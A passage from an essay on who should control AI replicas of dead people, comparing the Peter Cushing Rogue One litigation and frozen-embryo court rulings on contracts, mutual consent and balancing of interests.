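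Cushing died in 1994, and Tyburn never made the film. In 2016 the producers of the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One* used digital effects to give the actor Guy Henry Cushing's face. The production company, Lunak, had an agreement with Cushing's executors, although the film-makers did not believe they needed permission, according to the High Court's judgment in *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd v Tyburn Film Productions Ltd*. Nobody asked Tyburn for consent. Tyburn complained that it had spent about £250,000 on its own film and had lost the chance to release the first film starring Cushing after his death.

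Tyburn sued in 2021, claiming that the executors had broken the 1993 agreement and that Cushing's agent had induced them to do so. Tyburn settled its claims against the executors. Its only claim against Lunak and Lucasfilm, which owned the *Star Wars* rights, was for *unjust enrichment*, a claim to recover a benefit that the defendant unjustly gained at the claimant's expense.

Lunak and Lucasfilm asked the court to throw out the claim before trial. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, one of their arguments was that Cushing's 1976 contract for the original film already gave them the rights they needed. Three agreements, spread over forty years, might therefore have governed the use of his face. The first judge would not settle such difficult questions without a trial, and a second judge also let the claim continue.

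On December 18, 2025, the Court of Appeal dismissed Tyburn's claim. The judges assumed for the appeal that the film-makers had gained an unjust benefit and asked only whether they had gained it at Tyburn's expense. That requires something of value to pass from the claimant to the defendant. Tyburn had received a license to recreate Cushing in its own film and a promise that let it block other films. Lunak used rights in Cushing's performance and image, which belonged to his estate, rather than anything Tyburn had received. At most, the estate had broken its promise to Tyburn.

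Tyburn also argued that the 1993 and 2016 agreements were linked transactions that together moved value from Tyburn to the film-makers. The judges answered that the agreements were 23 years apart, and that Tyburn had gained rights under the first and given up nothing relevant. The UK Supreme Court refused Tyburn permission to appeal on May 6, 2026 (*Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd and another v Tyburn Film Productions Limited*).

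The judges noted that the law already has a remedy for these cases, a claim for inducing a breach of contract, which Tyburn had not brought against the film-makers. In English law, that claim generally requires that the outsider knew about the contract and meant to bring about the breach. The court did not decide that Tyburn's veto was invalid, that the estate was free to ignore it, or that an outsider can always disregard such a promise.

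Someone with a contractual veto should tell the studio or replica company about it before the estate signs anything. A company that has seen the agreement will find it much harder to claim it didn't know about the veto, and there may still be time to ask a court to stop the estate.

A veto of this kind can protect a family less than it appears to. Suppose a father promises his daughter in a binding contract that his estate won't license a replica without her consent, and his executor licenses one for a film anyway. If she finds out after the film's release, she may be able to sue the estate for damages, but damages wouldn't stop the film from being shown. They would also come out of money she might partly inherit, and contract law rarely compensates people for distress.

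### What a usable agreement needs to specify

An agreement about a replica should first say what the replica is for. The 1993 letter did this well in one respect, by tying Tyburn's permission to a particular film. "My wife may use a replica of me for private conversation" is a much better clause than "my family may preserve my digital legacy", which both sides of a family could quote against each other. If the person would accept a text chatbot but not a cloned voice, the agreement should say so.

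The agreement needs a separate clause on *audience*, because specifying a private purpose doesn't settle whether grandchildren or a new partner can use the replica. Where privacy matters, the agreement should also cover recordings of the replica. Otherwise, someone could keep it at home and still post clips.

The agreement should then name a *controller*, the person who decides questions that nobody foresaw. An Oregon couple's embryo agreement gave the wife the final decision if they couldn't agree. Forman recounts that the husband later wanted to donate the embryos because he regarded them as human lives, but the court let the wife have them destroyed. Naming one person avoids deadlock, but it lets that person overrule someone with deeply held objections. A couple who dislike that result can name a friend instead, or agree that the replica stays off while they disagree.

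The controller will eventually die, so the agreement needs to name a successor. Cushing tried to bind his executors in his letter, but it is better for the successor to sign as well, or at least receive a copy. The company may also change hands, so the agreement can require the family's fresh permission before a new owner runs the replica.

The clause on *changes* should specify who must sign. The forms in *Kass* required both spouses to sign a new statement. By contrast, the New York Appellate Digest describes a later case in which a couple's form allowed them to withdraw consent at any time, and the husband could stop his wife from using an embryo. For a replica, one sensible compromise is to let the survivors tighten the limits after the death but not loosen them. For example, they could make a public replica private but could not put a private one on television. The clause should also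 cover technical changes, since a company could add a voice or switch language models without changing the contract.

The last term is when the agreement *ends*. The lack of a time limit counted against the agreement in *A.Z.*, but a fixed limit can also cause trouble. In a Washington State case that Forman cites, a couple's contract said their embryos would be destroyed after five years. By the time they went to court, the wife wanted to use the embryos and the husband wanted to donate them. The court applied the five-year term, which neither of them wanted. A replica agreement could avoid this by ending after a set period unless the controller renews it. It could also state whether the company must then delete the recordings and the trained model or return the recordings to the family.

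## Requiring everyone's agreement at the time of use

In the Washington case, a court applied a five-year limit that neither the husband nor the wife still wanted. Contemporaneous mutual consent avoids this because a form no longer binds the progenitors once either has changed their mind. The embryos then stay frozen, and nobody may use, donate or destroy them until the two agree again.

A similar rule for AI replicas would let a widow talk to a replica of her husband only while everyone entitled to decide still agreed. The family wouldn't have to argue about what an old form meant. But someone would have to determine who is entitled to decide, and the husband, who has the best claim, can no longer agree or object.

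### Coleman's argument for a right to change one's mind

In *Procreative Liberty and Contemporaneous Choice*, Coleman (1999) proposes the rule as an alternative to enforcing embryo agreements. He imagines a couple who agree before treatment that, if they divorce, the clinic should donate their leftover embryos to an infertile couple. Several years later they have two children and nine frozen embryos, and their marriage is failing. The husband wants to follow the agreement, but the wife now knows what it is like to be a parent and can't accept strangers giving birth to her genetic children and raising them.

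A defender of the contract approach would say that donating the embryos respects the wife's own decision. Coleman replies that it respects the decision of the person she was before she had children, while the person she is now has to live with the result.

Courts enforce ordinary contracts even when people regret them. To explain why embryos are different, Coleman distinguishes waiving a right, which means giving it up when one could use it, from alienating it, which means promising now to give it up later. A woman can consent to an adoption after her baby is born, but in most states a promise she made while pregnant doesn't bind her. A promise never to divorce has no legal force either. Coleman wants the right to decide about one's embryos to work the same way.

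Coleman's main reason is that choices about embryos are central to a person's identity. People also can't predict how they will feel after a change like becoming a parent, and a clinic that demands a decision before starting treatment pressures patients to commit. He also argues that families should rely more on trust than on legal threats. Some evidence for the point about prediction comes from a study of 41 couples who recorded a choice about their embryos before and after treatment. Only 12 kept the same choice.

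Critics can call this paternalistic, since it stops adults from making binding commitments. Coleman answers that enforcing an earlier commitment also overrides what a person wants now, for the benefit of her earlier self. He accepts that people sometimes bind themselves for good reason, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, but he doubts that anyone signs a clinic form to guard against a future weakness of will.

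That is probably true of clinic forms, but a promise about a replica could be different. A man who knows he copes badly with loss might ask his sister to hold him to a promise never to build a replica of his wife. If, a week after the funeral, he begs his sister to release him from the promise, it isn't obvious that his present wishes deserve more respect than his earlier ones.

### Embryo disputes in Iowa, Missouri and England

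The Iowa Supreme Court's *In Re the Marriage of Witten* (2003) concerned 17 embryos that Tamera and Trip Witten had stored at a medical center in Nebraska. Their storage agreement required both spouses' signatures to release any of them. When they divorced, Tamera wanted to use the embryos and offered to let Trip either act as a father or give up his parental rights. She refused to destroy them or donate them to another couple. Trip also opposed destroying them and would have accepted donation, but he didn't want Tamera to use them.

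Tamera argued that the court should treat the embryos as children and place them with whichever parent served their best interests. The judges answered that the dispute was about whether the Wittens would become parents at all. They then adopted Coleman's rule, so in Iowa a couple's agreement about embryos now holds only until one of them gives written notice of a change of mind. Like the Massachusetts judges in *A.Z.*, they noted that the law makes parents wait before giving up a newborn, and they added that a divorce automatically cancels gifts to the former spouse in an earlier will. They also refused to weigh the Wittens' interests against each other, because that would let a judge make a decision they considered too personal for courts.

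As a result, neither Tamera nor Trip could do anything with the embryos without the other's written consent, and whoever opposed destroying them had to pay for storage. *Witten* is a weak test of the rule because the storage agreement already required both signatures, and the trial judge had reached the same result by enforcing that agreement.

In *McQueen v. Gadberry* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 2016), Jalesia McQueen wanted to use two embryos that she and Justin Gadberry had frozen, and he objected. According to CBS News' *Missouri appeals court*, the embryos had been in storage since 2007 and the couple had separated in 2010. The trial judge called the embryos "marital property of a special character" and awarded them to the couple jointly, so neither could use them without the other's agreement.

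The appeals court upheld the award by two votes to one. Progress Educational Trust's *Missouri court rules frozen embryos are property not people* quotes the majority's concern that a ruling for McQueen would subject Gadberry to "unwarranted governmental intrusion" into his decision about having more children. McQueen reasonably asked what right the government had to keep the embryos from her, since an order that forbids someone to use her own embryos is also an intrusion.

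The result was harshest in England. Natallie Evans and Howard Johnston began fertility treatment in 2001, and she then had cancer treatment that left her infertile. New Law Journal's *Evans loses final frozen embryo court battle* (2007) recounts that Johnston withdrew his consent after they split up in 2002. British law let either of them withdraw consent until a doctor placed an embryo in the womb. The English courts ruled against Evans, and she took her case to the European Court of Human Rights.

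The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Evans in *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007). According to Progress Educational Trust's *European court rules against Natallie Evans in frozen embryo case*, the judges thought British law struck a fair balance and that countries had wide freedom here because Europe had no consensus. A summary on the legal research site Lexploria adds that a legislature may prefer a clear rule, which gives certainty and maintains public confidence, to weighing the interests in each case. The ruling lets a country adopt such a rule but doesn't require one.

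British law also differed from Coleman's proposal in what happened after a refusal. In Iowa, a disagreement leaves the embryos frozen. In Britain, Johnston could withdraw his consent to storage as well as to use, and the clinic could not keep the embryos without his consent to storage, so a disagreement could end in their destruction.

### The advantage of wanting nothing to happen

Trip Witten, Gadberry and Johnston all wanted to prevent the use of embryos, and all three succeeded. The main objection to requiring mutual consent is that it favors the person who opposes use, even though it seems to treat both people equally. Someone who wants to use the embryos needs the other person's signature, and the other person can prevent it simply by waiting. The longer the wait, the more it harms a woman who hopes to carry a pregnancy herself.

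The rule also gives people a reason to bargain with their consent. A husband who doesn't much mind whether his wife uses the embryos could refuse to sign until she gives up her share of the house. Similarly, a son who rarely thinks about his father's replica could threaten to withdraw his consent while the family divides the estate.

Coleman concedes that his rule favours the person who refuses. He defends it on the grounds that unwanted genetic parenthood lasts a lifetime, while storing an embryo leaves both people free to agree later. If the other partner can no longer have genetic children, he argues, that is because of age or illness, not anything the person who refuses did. For Evans, though, the freedom to agree later was of little use once Johnston had decided to refuse.

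Schlesinger (2021), in *Disputes Over Frozen Embryos in Family Law Cases*, starts from a similar concern. He finds that courts are very reluctant to make anyone a parent against their wishes and proposes a rule of "counsel or contemporaneous mutual consent". The name suggests that an advance agreement could bind people who had legal advice, while everyone else would need to agree at the time of use. If so, the rule would partly answer the objection, because someone in Evans's position could get a reliable promise before treatment began.

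Kirschbaum (2019), in *Who Gets the Frozen Embryos During a Divorce?*, thinks permanent deadlock is unlikely because most couples want their divorce finished, many clinics eventually discard unused embryos, and storage costs between $300 and $1,200 a year. But these pressures don't affect both sides equally. A clinic's deadline helps the person who wants the embryos discarded, and a wife desperate to finish the divorce has less bargaining power.

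Kirschbaum also considers a woman who puts off having children because her husband has signed the embryos over to her. Kirschbaum proposes warning couples that such a clause may not be enforceable, so that nobody relies on it. This warning is fairer than surprising the woman later, but it still leaves her without the security she wanted.

In her better argument, Kirschbaum asks whether any court should have the power to force parenthood on someone, however sympathetic the person who wants the embryos may be. By her count, only Massachusetts, Iowa and Missouri had adopted the rule she favors by 2019. *Disposition of Pre-Embryos Upon Dissolution of Marriage in Colorado* reports that a majority of the Colorado Supreme Court preferred to start from the couple's contract.

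The defense is weaker for replicas because nobody becomes a parent when a widow builds one. Her daughter may be badly upset to learn that a chatbot is writing to her mother in her father's manner, but she can avoid the chatbot, whereas Johnston could not have avoided being a genetic father. Avoiding the replica gets much harder if the widow puts it on television. An argument for the daughter's veto would have to rest on harms like these, which vary a great deal from one replica to another.

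### When one of the deciders has died

A dead person can't consent at the time of use, so the rule, read literally, would forbid every replica of a dead person, even one that the person spent their last months helping to build.

Coleman's main argument also doesn't apply after a death. He gives priority to a person's present wishes because that person will have to live with the consequences, and a dead father won't. Coleman still thinks the father's wishes should count because honoring them reassures the living, which is much the same reason *Postmortem Privacy* gives.

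One fix is to treat the dead person's last known wish as still in force. Coleman proposes this for embryos. If both partners agreed to donate them and one dies, the survivor can go ahead unless there is evidence that the dead partner had changed their mind. If the dead partner had refused, the survivor can't donate them.

For replicas, this repair gives the dead person a veto, but in practice the veto depends on whoever has evidence of their wishes. A daughter could stop her mother if she had a letter from her father saying "no replica", but not if she had only her own objection. The repair also gives up most of what made the rule attractive, because the father can no longer change his mind and his family has to follow an old statement, much as it would under the contract approach. If he never said anything, there is no last wish to continue, and the family still has to choose a default rule.

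Coleman would allow rare exceptions. The New York State task force that he directed imagined an accident that kills a husband and all of the couple's children. He had asked for their remaining embryos to be destroyed, but his widow may reasonably believe he would now want her to have the chance of another family. The task force proposed letting a court override his instructions in such extraordinary circumstances. A similar exception for replicas might help a woman whose husband refused one because he expected to tell their children his stories himself, but then died before the youngest could talk. Grief makes many situations feel extraordinary, however, so a court would have to keep the exception narrow.

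Another fix is to leave out the dead person and require all the survivors to agree, which gives each of them a veto. If a man leaves a widow and four children, and each is 80% likely to agree independently of the others, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real relatives influence one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a family that mostly favors a replica could still end up without one.

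Unanimity also depends on who counts as a survivor. Counting siblings gives the man's brother a veto, and excluding unmarried partners denies one to the woman he lived with. Coleman addresses a smaller version of this problem for embryos made from donor sperm. While the couple is married, he gives both partners a say, because both could become legal parents. After a divorce, he gives the decision to the woman alone, because her former husband has neither a genetic link to the embryos nor any legal duty to a future child. There is no comparable test for deciding which relatives should have a say over a replica. Worse, if all the survivors who count agree, they can build a replica that the dead man had clearly refused.

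### Consent from the dead person and each user

The remaining fix is to require consent only from the dead person and from each person who will use the replica. A person can veto their own replica by refusing it before they die or by never agreeing to it. Each user can veto only their own involvement. If a widow accepts her husband's invitation to talk to his replica and their son declines, she can use it, but it must not contact him.

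Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend a similar rule, the principle of mutual consent, under which a provider should have the agreement of both the data donor and the service interactants. In their example, Henry secretly prepaid for a replica of himself. Under this principle, the company would have had to ask Rebecca and Simon before sending them anything, and Simon would have received no reminders after saying no.

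The principle doesn't help a relative who objects to other people's use. Suppose Henry had invited only Rebecca, and she had accepted. Simon would not be an interactant, so the provider wouldn't need his consent, even if he thought the replica was an insult to their father. The principle also doesn't protect an old friend whose letters went into the replica, unless she will also talk to it. The fans' avatar of Qiao Renliang would violate the principle because the singer never agreed to it, but his parents' objection would be irrelevant.

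Leaving objecting relatives out of the consent requirement is defensible for a private replica, where their claim to interfere is weakest, but harder to defend once the replica has an audience. Even if everyone who watches a public avatar consents, the provider could still have it tell a dead man's whole town things that his daughter then has to answer for.

The replica Michael Bommer made with the company Eternos shows why the two consents need to stay separate. Shi and DiFranzo, citing Associated Press reporting, describe how he recorded 300 phrases so that the system could synthesize his voice, and answered questions about his life and views. The replica could then answer new questions. Bommer welcomed the project, but his wife, Anett, was unsure whether she would use the replica after his death.

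Bommer's recordings are good evidence that he consented to creating a replica, but they don't show whether Anett consented to interact with it. If the rule treated these as a single decision, her uncertainty could have stopped him from making something he wanted to leave behind, or his enthusiasm could have committed her to conversations she didn't want. If the rule separates them, he can make the replica and she can leave it switched off. Shi and DiFranzo add that a provider should let her pause or delete it without suggesting that she has failed to remember him.

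Coleman's argument fits consent to interact much better than consent to create. Anett could not know in advance how it would feel to hear her husband's voice answer a question he had never heard. She would also be the one living with the replica, so her wishes at the time should outweigh anything she said while he was alive. She might use the replica at first, stop after a few months and start again two years later. Her husband could not revise his consent to its creation after his death, which is a reason to interpret that consent cautiously when the company wants to add something new.

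Anett is free to stop using the replica, but that gives other relatives no veto. If a stepson wanted to use the same replica and Bommer had agreed, Anett's refusal to talk to it would not by itself stop him. She could stop him only if she also controlled the replica, as the German press report says she was meant to.

### What "leave things as they are" means for a running replica

When a couple can't agree about an embryo, Coleman and the Iowa court say it should stay frozen. This works as a default because nobody becomes a parent while the embryo is frozen, and the couple can still choose any of the other options later. The main drawbacks are the storage bill and the time that passes.

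A replica that nobody has built yet has an equally clear default, which is not to build it. But suppose a widow has talked to a replica of her husband every evening for a year when her daughter first objects. Leaving things as they are could mean letting the conversations continue, or it could mean switching the replica off but keeping the files, which is the closest thing to a freezer. Keeping the replica running gives the widow everything she wants and the daughter nothing, and switching it off does the reverse.

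Pausing the replica fits Coleman's reasoning better, because a paused replica produces no new statements and the family can restart it. But pausing takes away something the widow already has, whereas Tamera Witten lost only the chance to use her embryos. Keeping the replica running, however, rewards whoever acts first. A son could build a replica the night after the funeral and then insist that nobody can switch it off without his agreement.

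The provider's updates and the widow's conversations can both change a running replica. A family that agrees to "no changes" while it argues would need the provider to keep the old version available, which the provider may be unable or unwilling to do.

It is also unclear when the time of use is over. Coleman considers a couple who donate nine embryos to a patient who uses only four in her first attempt. Nobody can undo the use of those four, but the New York task force thought the couple could still withdraw the other five until a particular patient had begun hormone treatment in reliance on them. Each new conversation with a replica is likewise a separate use. If a daughter had a right to withdraw her consent, she could prevent future conversations but not undo past ones.

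Iowa's rule also limits the objector, because destroying an embryo requires both people's consent too. If a court applied the same rule to the widow and her daughter, the daughter could have the replica switched off but could not have it deleted unless her mother agreed. Her mother would have to pay the company to keep it, because she would be the one opposing deletion.

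## Weighing one person's interests against another's

Iowa's rule could leave the widow and her daughter permanently deadlocked. A judge could end the deadlock by balancing their interests and deciding for one of them. Tennessee's highest court first used this method in 1992, in a dispute between a couple who had no agreement to enforce.

### The seven embryos in Davis v. Davis

Mary Sue and Junior Davis had been through five tubal pregnancies, a failed adoption and six rounds of fertility treatment by December 1988, when a doctor collected nine of Mary Sue's eggs. One more transfer failed, and the remaining seven embryos went into a freezer in Knoxville. Junior filed for divorce two months later. The couple had never discussed what would happen to the embryos if they separated, and they hadn't signed a form, apparently because the clinic was moving and couldn't find its forms in time.

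The trial judge decided that the embryos were children and gave them to Mary Sue. The Court of Appeals gave the couple joint control, which in practice would have given Junior a veto, since experts thought the embryos would last only about two years. By the time the case reached the Tennessee Supreme Court, both had remarried. Mary Sue now wanted to donate the embryos to a childless couple, and Junior wanted the clinic to discard them.

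In *Davis v. Davis*, Justice Martha Daughtrey (1992) set out how courts should resolve disputes over frozen embryos. A court should first follow what the two people want, if they agree. If they don't, it should enforce any earlier agreement between them. It should weigh their interests only if there is no such agreement.

When a court does weigh interests, the person who wants to avoid parenthood should ordinarily win, provided the other has a reasonable chance of becoming a parent some other way. Daughtrey considered the right to have children and the right not to have them equally important, so this presumption has to rest on what each person would lose. Someone who loses the embryos but can try again may still become a parent, while a man who becomes a father against his will can't reverse it.

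Junior's childhood strengthened his case. His parents had divorced when he was five, he grew up in a church-run home for boys, and he saw his father only three more times. He didn't want a child of his to grow up without both parents, and a couple who received the embryos might also divorce. Mary Sue would have to live with knowing that her treatment had achieved nothing. The court thought this a real burden but a lighter one than his, and ruled for Junior. It added that the case would have been closer if she had wanted to use the embryos herself and had no other reasonable way to become a parent. It also denied that it was creating an "automatic veto".

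### When the embryos are a last chance

Twenty years later, a Pennsylvania court faced that closer case. Doctors diagnosed Andrea Reiss with breast cancer in 2003, when she was 36. She put off chemotherapy so that she and her husband, Bret Reber, could create 13 embryos, then went through two surgeries, eight rounds of chemotherapy and 37 of radiation. Reber filed for divorce in 2006 and later had a son with another woman. By the time a judge ruled on the embryos, Reiss was 44 and had no children.

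In *Reber v. Reiss* (2012), Judge Strassburger of the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld the award of the embryos to Reiss because they were probably her only chance of having a genetic child. No medical expert had testified to this. The court relied on her own account of her test results and on her age and treatment.

Reber, who was adopted, didn't want a child who would never know its father, but Reiss said he could be involved. Reber also said that he had agreed to the treatment only as a "safeguard". The court answered that the safeguard was meant for infertility. Reber feared having to pay child support, so Reiss's lawyer offered to set aside savings and life insurance to reimburse him. A parent in Pennsylvania can't bargain away a child's right to support, so the trial judge didn't rely on Reiss's promises about money, but still ruled for her.

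The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. appeals court upholds awarding of embryos to wife* (2012) noted that high courts in six other states had refused to force parenthood on an unwilling person. The Pennsylvania ruling didn't commit the state to balancing the parties' interests in future cases, though. *Responding to Reber*, a law-review comment, describes the ruling as "fact-sensitive".

### The factors in Colorado and Maryland

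The most influential list of what a judge should weigh comes from the Colorado Supreme Court's *In re Marriage of Rooks* (2018). Mandy and Drake Rooks had three children through fertility treatment and six frozen embryos left when they divorced. She wanted to use them, and he wanted no more children with her. Their clinic form left the decision to the divorce court. By four votes to three, the justices told courts to consider:

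- what the person who wants to keep the embryos plans to do with them (having a child oneself counts for more than donating them);
- whether that person could have biological children in another way;
- why the couple sought treatment in the first place;
- the emotional, financial and practical hardship for the person who wants to avoid genetic parenthood;
- whether either person is acting in bad faith or using the embryos as leverage in the divorce;
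- anything else that matters in the couple's particular situation.

The justices also barred courts from considering whether the person who wants a child can afford one or could adopt instead, and from refusing her merely because of how many children she already has. The trial judge had given weight to Mandy Rooks's lack of income and her three children, so the justices sent the case back for a new decision.

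Maryland adopted the Colorado list in 2021 in *Jocelyn P. v. Joshua P.*, a case about a couple with one child and one remaining embryo. Jocelyn wanted to use the embryo, and Joshua wanted it destroyed or donated. The clinic's form provided for disposition of embryos "in a manner mutually agreed upon by the partners", and the trial judge took this to mean that neither could act alone. Judge Leahy held that the clause recorded the clinic's policy and did not show what the couple had chosen. Such boilerplate doesn't bind a couple, but a judge can still consider it alongside other evidence when weighing their interests.

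Jocelyn had also testified that, before the treatment, she and Joshua agreed to use every embryo. The case went back for the trial judge to decide whether this was a binding promise meant to survive a divorce. A binding promise would settle the dispute, but even a non-binding one would be evidence of why they had sought treatment. Leahy added that Jocelyn, who had been through seven failed inseminations before the treatment, shouldn't lose ground merely because she was physically able to repeat it. The trial judge had to ask whether another attempt was reasonable, given her age, the toll on her and the chance of success.

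Leahy also doubted the presumption in *Davis*, because if the two rights are equal, it is hard to see why a court should start by favoring the person avoiding parenthood. That seems logically right, but a court could still think that unwanted parenthood is usually the greater loss.

### What most courts do now

Most American courts that have faced the question enforce an agreement if they find one and weigh interests only if they don't. Leahy reported this in 2021, relying on a 2019 Connecticut decision. In October 2025, Judge Brown followed the same order in *Elken v. Bain* and extended Colorado's method to unmarried couples. The table covers the leading rulings and two statutes, not every state.

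| Approach | States |
|---|---|
| Enforce an agreement first, and weigh interests if there isn't one | Tennessee, Colorado, Maryland, Illinois |
| Enforce an agreement (the leading case did not turn on balancing) | New York, Oregon, Texas, Connecticut |
| Weigh interests if either person has changed their mind | New Jersey |
| Weighed interests once, without adopting a general rule | Pennsylvania |
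| Require both people's consent at the time of use | Iowa, Massachusetts, Missouri |
| Follow a priority fixed by statute | Arizona, Louisiana |

Rachael Elken and Tyler Bain created four embryos while planning a family. Their relationship ended after an argument turned violent. Elken, who was 38 and had no children when she sued, wanted to use the embryos. Bain, who already had two children, wanted the embryos to go anonymously to another couple. The trial judge found that the embryos were Elken's best chance of becoming a genetic mother, though doctors had since collected twenty more of her eggs. The judge also believed Bain's testimony that he couldn't walk away if she had his baby. He ordered the donation, and the appeals court upheld his decision.

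A 2018 Arizona statute takes this weighing away from judges by requiring divorce courts to award embryos to the spouse who intends to let them develop to birth, even if the couple had agreed otherwise. The other spouse normally has no parental duties towards the child. Under this rule, Reiss would have won without relying on her cancer, and Mary Sue Davis would probably have won too.

A legislature could fix the weights for replicas in the same way, for instance by always preferring the relative who wants a private one. Families would then know the outcome in advance, but a daughter with an unusually strong objection would have no chance to explain it.

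### Applying the factors to a replica

In Colorado disputes over frozen embryos, someone who wants to use them to have a child herself has a stronger claim than someone who wants to donate them. By the same reasoning, a widow who wants to talk to a replica of her husband has a stronger claim than a son who wants to open it to the public. The size of the audience also matters, because the objector may have to face anyone who hears the replica. But a smaller audience can be more painful if it is closer to the objector. Bain could accept strangers raising his genetic child more easily than his former partner raising it in his own community. Similarly, a son might mind a museum exhibit in another city less than a replica in his stepmother's home.

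In a replica dispute, the nearest equivalent to having children another way is remembering the dead person another way. If a judge refuses a replica, a widow with forty hours of home video loses less than a man whose mother died when he was two and left a handful of letters. The man needs a replica more because he has so little of his mother, but for the same reason his replica would contain more invention. Reiss's case didn't raise this problem, because her embryos were no less hers genetically for being her last.

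A judge can take the old videos into account while accepting that they are a poorer substitute for some people than for others. The widow could object that Colorado judges can't tell a woman to adopt, so they shouldn't tell a widow to watch videos, which don't answer back. She is right that videos can't reply, but the Colorado Supreme Court excluded adoption to protect a right to genetic parenthood, and nobody has a comparable right to converse with an imitation of their husband.

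A judge should also ask why the dead person made the records. If a father made recordings so that his children could have a replica, they count in favor of one, much as the reason for creating Reiss's embryos counted in her favor. Voicemails about errands don't show much either way, and a diary he kept for his therapist counts against a replica. Maryland's treatment of promises that may not be binding can guide a judge when a father told his daughter that only the family would ever use his recordings. She may have no contract to enforce, but the promise is still evidence of why he made them.

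The dissent in *Rooks* helps describe the hardship to the objector. A former spouse in Colorado who hasn't consented isn't the legal parent of the resulting child, so Justice Hood had to explain how else Drake Rooks would suffer if he lost. Hood pointed out that acquaintances might tell Rooks how his daughter was doing, that the child might come looking for him, and that he might feel she was his. Similarly, a woman who objected to a replica of her father might hear from a neighbor what it had said, or get a message from it. She might also feel drawn to it while thinking it a fraud.

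Keeping the replica private would prevent most remarks from neighbors, and a ban on contacting her would prevent the messages, but she would still be distressed to know the replica exists. A judge should give that distress some weight, but less than the other harms, because almost any objector could claim it.

An offer from the person who wants the replica can reduce the hardship. Reiss's willingness to let Reber know the child helped her case, but her promise about child support didn't. A widow's promise never to post clips should likewise count only to the extent that someone could enforce it.

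Either side could act in bad faith. A son might threaten to publish his father's replica unless his sister sells him the house, or she might object to the replica only to get a better price for the house. Earning money from a replica isn't dishonest in itself, but a son who charges for access can't also cite his need for private comfort. An heir who objects because a second replica would reduce her licensing fees isn't protecting her father's dignity.

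Some parts of the embryo test have no counterpart for replicas. People don't become too old to use a replica, although an elderly widow may not have long to use one. The bans on considering income and existing children are meant to stop judges from limiting family size, and a replica doesn't add a child to a family.

The embryo courts weighed two constitutional rights that they considered equal. Neither a widow's wish to hear her husband again nor a daughter's wish that nobody imitate him has that status. The *Davis* presumption doesn't fit replicas well either, because a replica doesn't make anyone a parent.

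Daughtrey also had only two people to consider, the progenitors, and she left the decision to them because nobody else bore the consequences in the same way. In a dispute over a replica, a judge would first have to decide whose interests to count. Three aunts who dislike the idea shouldn't prevail over one widow just because they outnumber her.

### What research on bereaved people can add

Weighing a widow's comfort against a daughter's distress would be easier if researchers had measured both. In *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2025) analyzed 129 survey responses in a study of relatives of cancer patients who had died. The survey covered willingness to use AI mourning technologies, such as replicas and virtual memorials, and included a standard questionnaire on complicated grief, which is grief that stays intense and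 disabling for unusually long.

Respondents with higher grief scores were more willing to use the technology (a correlation of 0.43) and reported using it more (0.45), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The survey did not measure whether anyone felt better or worse as a result. It therefore would not support the widow's lawyer in arguing that people in the worst pain turn to replicas because they help, or the daughter's lawyer in arguing that replicas keep people in pain.

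The sample is also a poor match for many family disputes. Eighty of the 129 respondents were aged 18 to 25 and none was over 60, so we can infer very little from the results about a woman who has lost her husband of forty years.

Fu and colleagues also describe research by Pizzoli and colleagues on virtual-reality treatments for grief. They report that people with high grief scores were more likely to have trouble separating an AI-generated likeness from reality. If the same is true of replicas, the people who most want one may also be most at risk from it, but a judge would need much more than a second-hand summary before refusing a widow a replica on that ground.

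Li and Lan's interviews with users give more direct evidence of the effects of actual use, and the blurred memories they found give a judge reason to ask about accuracy. But interviews without a comparison group can't show how common the problem is, or how the same people would have fared without a replica. Both studies also concern people's own use of replicas, so neither measures the harm to a relative who objects to someone else's use.

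With so little evidence, the result may depend on who has to prove their case. A widow will usually be unable to prove that a replica is good for her, as will a daughter trying to prove that it does harm. For a private replica, it seems fairer to require proof from the objector, because she is asking a court to interfere with how someone else mourns. Someone who wants to present a replica to the public should have to justify doing so.

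Evidence about the people in the case is more useful than averages. A judge can hear how often the widow uses the replica, whether she has stopped seeing her friends, and what her doctor thinks. The Pennsylvania court decided largely on Reiss's own testimony. Even so, a fertility expert in *Elken* could help the judge rank Elken's options for having a child by their chances of success, and a grief counselor would struggle to do the same for ways of mourning.

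### Objections to leaving the decision to a judge

One objection is that nobody can predict the result. *Colorado Supreme Court Hears Important Case Re Constitutional Issues*, by the law professor I. Glenn Cohen (2018), observed that 25 years of embryo disputes had come out "in a myriad of ways". Colorado's list of factors hasn't solved the problem. Colorado Lawyer's *In re Marriage of Fabos* (2022) describes a case in which a wife wanted to donate two embryos and her husband objected. She won at first, but the appeals court eventually ordered judgment for him, because a wish to donate counts for less than a wish to avoid genetic parenthood. A wish to donate normally counts for less than a wish to have a child, too, yet Bain's wish to donate prevailed over Elken's wish to become a mother.

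Brown explained the difference by saying that Bain wanted to avoid parenthood with Elken in particular. That distinction is sensible, but Elken could hardly have known in advance that it would decide her case. The appeals court also asked only whether the trial judge's decision was within the range of reasonable options, so if another judge had ruled for Elken on the same evidence, which was possible, the appeals court might have upheld that ruling too.

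Daughtrey considered several simpler rules, such as always letting the woman decide, dividing the embryos equally, or always ruling for the person avoiding parenthood. She rejected them, although they would have been clear and predictable, because she thought a fair answer depended on the facts. Couples can avoid the uncertainty of a case-by-case decision by making an agreement, but it is too late for that when a family's father has already died. Presumptions would help such a family more. For example, a court could allow a private replica unless the objector shows a specific harm.

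Lawsuits would be slow and expensive even with presumptions. Elken sued in March 2023, went through a two-day trial, and got a final decision from the appeals court in October 2025. Few families will go through that over a phone app, so mediators may use these factors more often than judges.

Another objection is that judges should not rank people's grief. Justice Hood made a similar argument about parenthood in his dissent. He wrote that if a court stays out, the obstacle to Mandy Rooks having another child is her former husband, but if it awards her the embryos, the state makes him a parent against his will. A judge who decides between a widow and a daughter could likewise seem to declare that one of them loved the dead man more.

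The majority in *Rooks* answered that the couple had asked for a decision and that a court can't "simply do nothing". Doing nothing would also favor one side, as it does under Iowa's rule.

A judge can also decide without measuring anyone's grief, by looking at who will hear the replica, whose messages were used to build it, and whether it will contact people who don't want to hear from it. The Colorado justices' list of forbidden considerations is a useful model. A court could similarly refuse to hear evidence about how soon the widow began dating again or how rarely the daughter visited.

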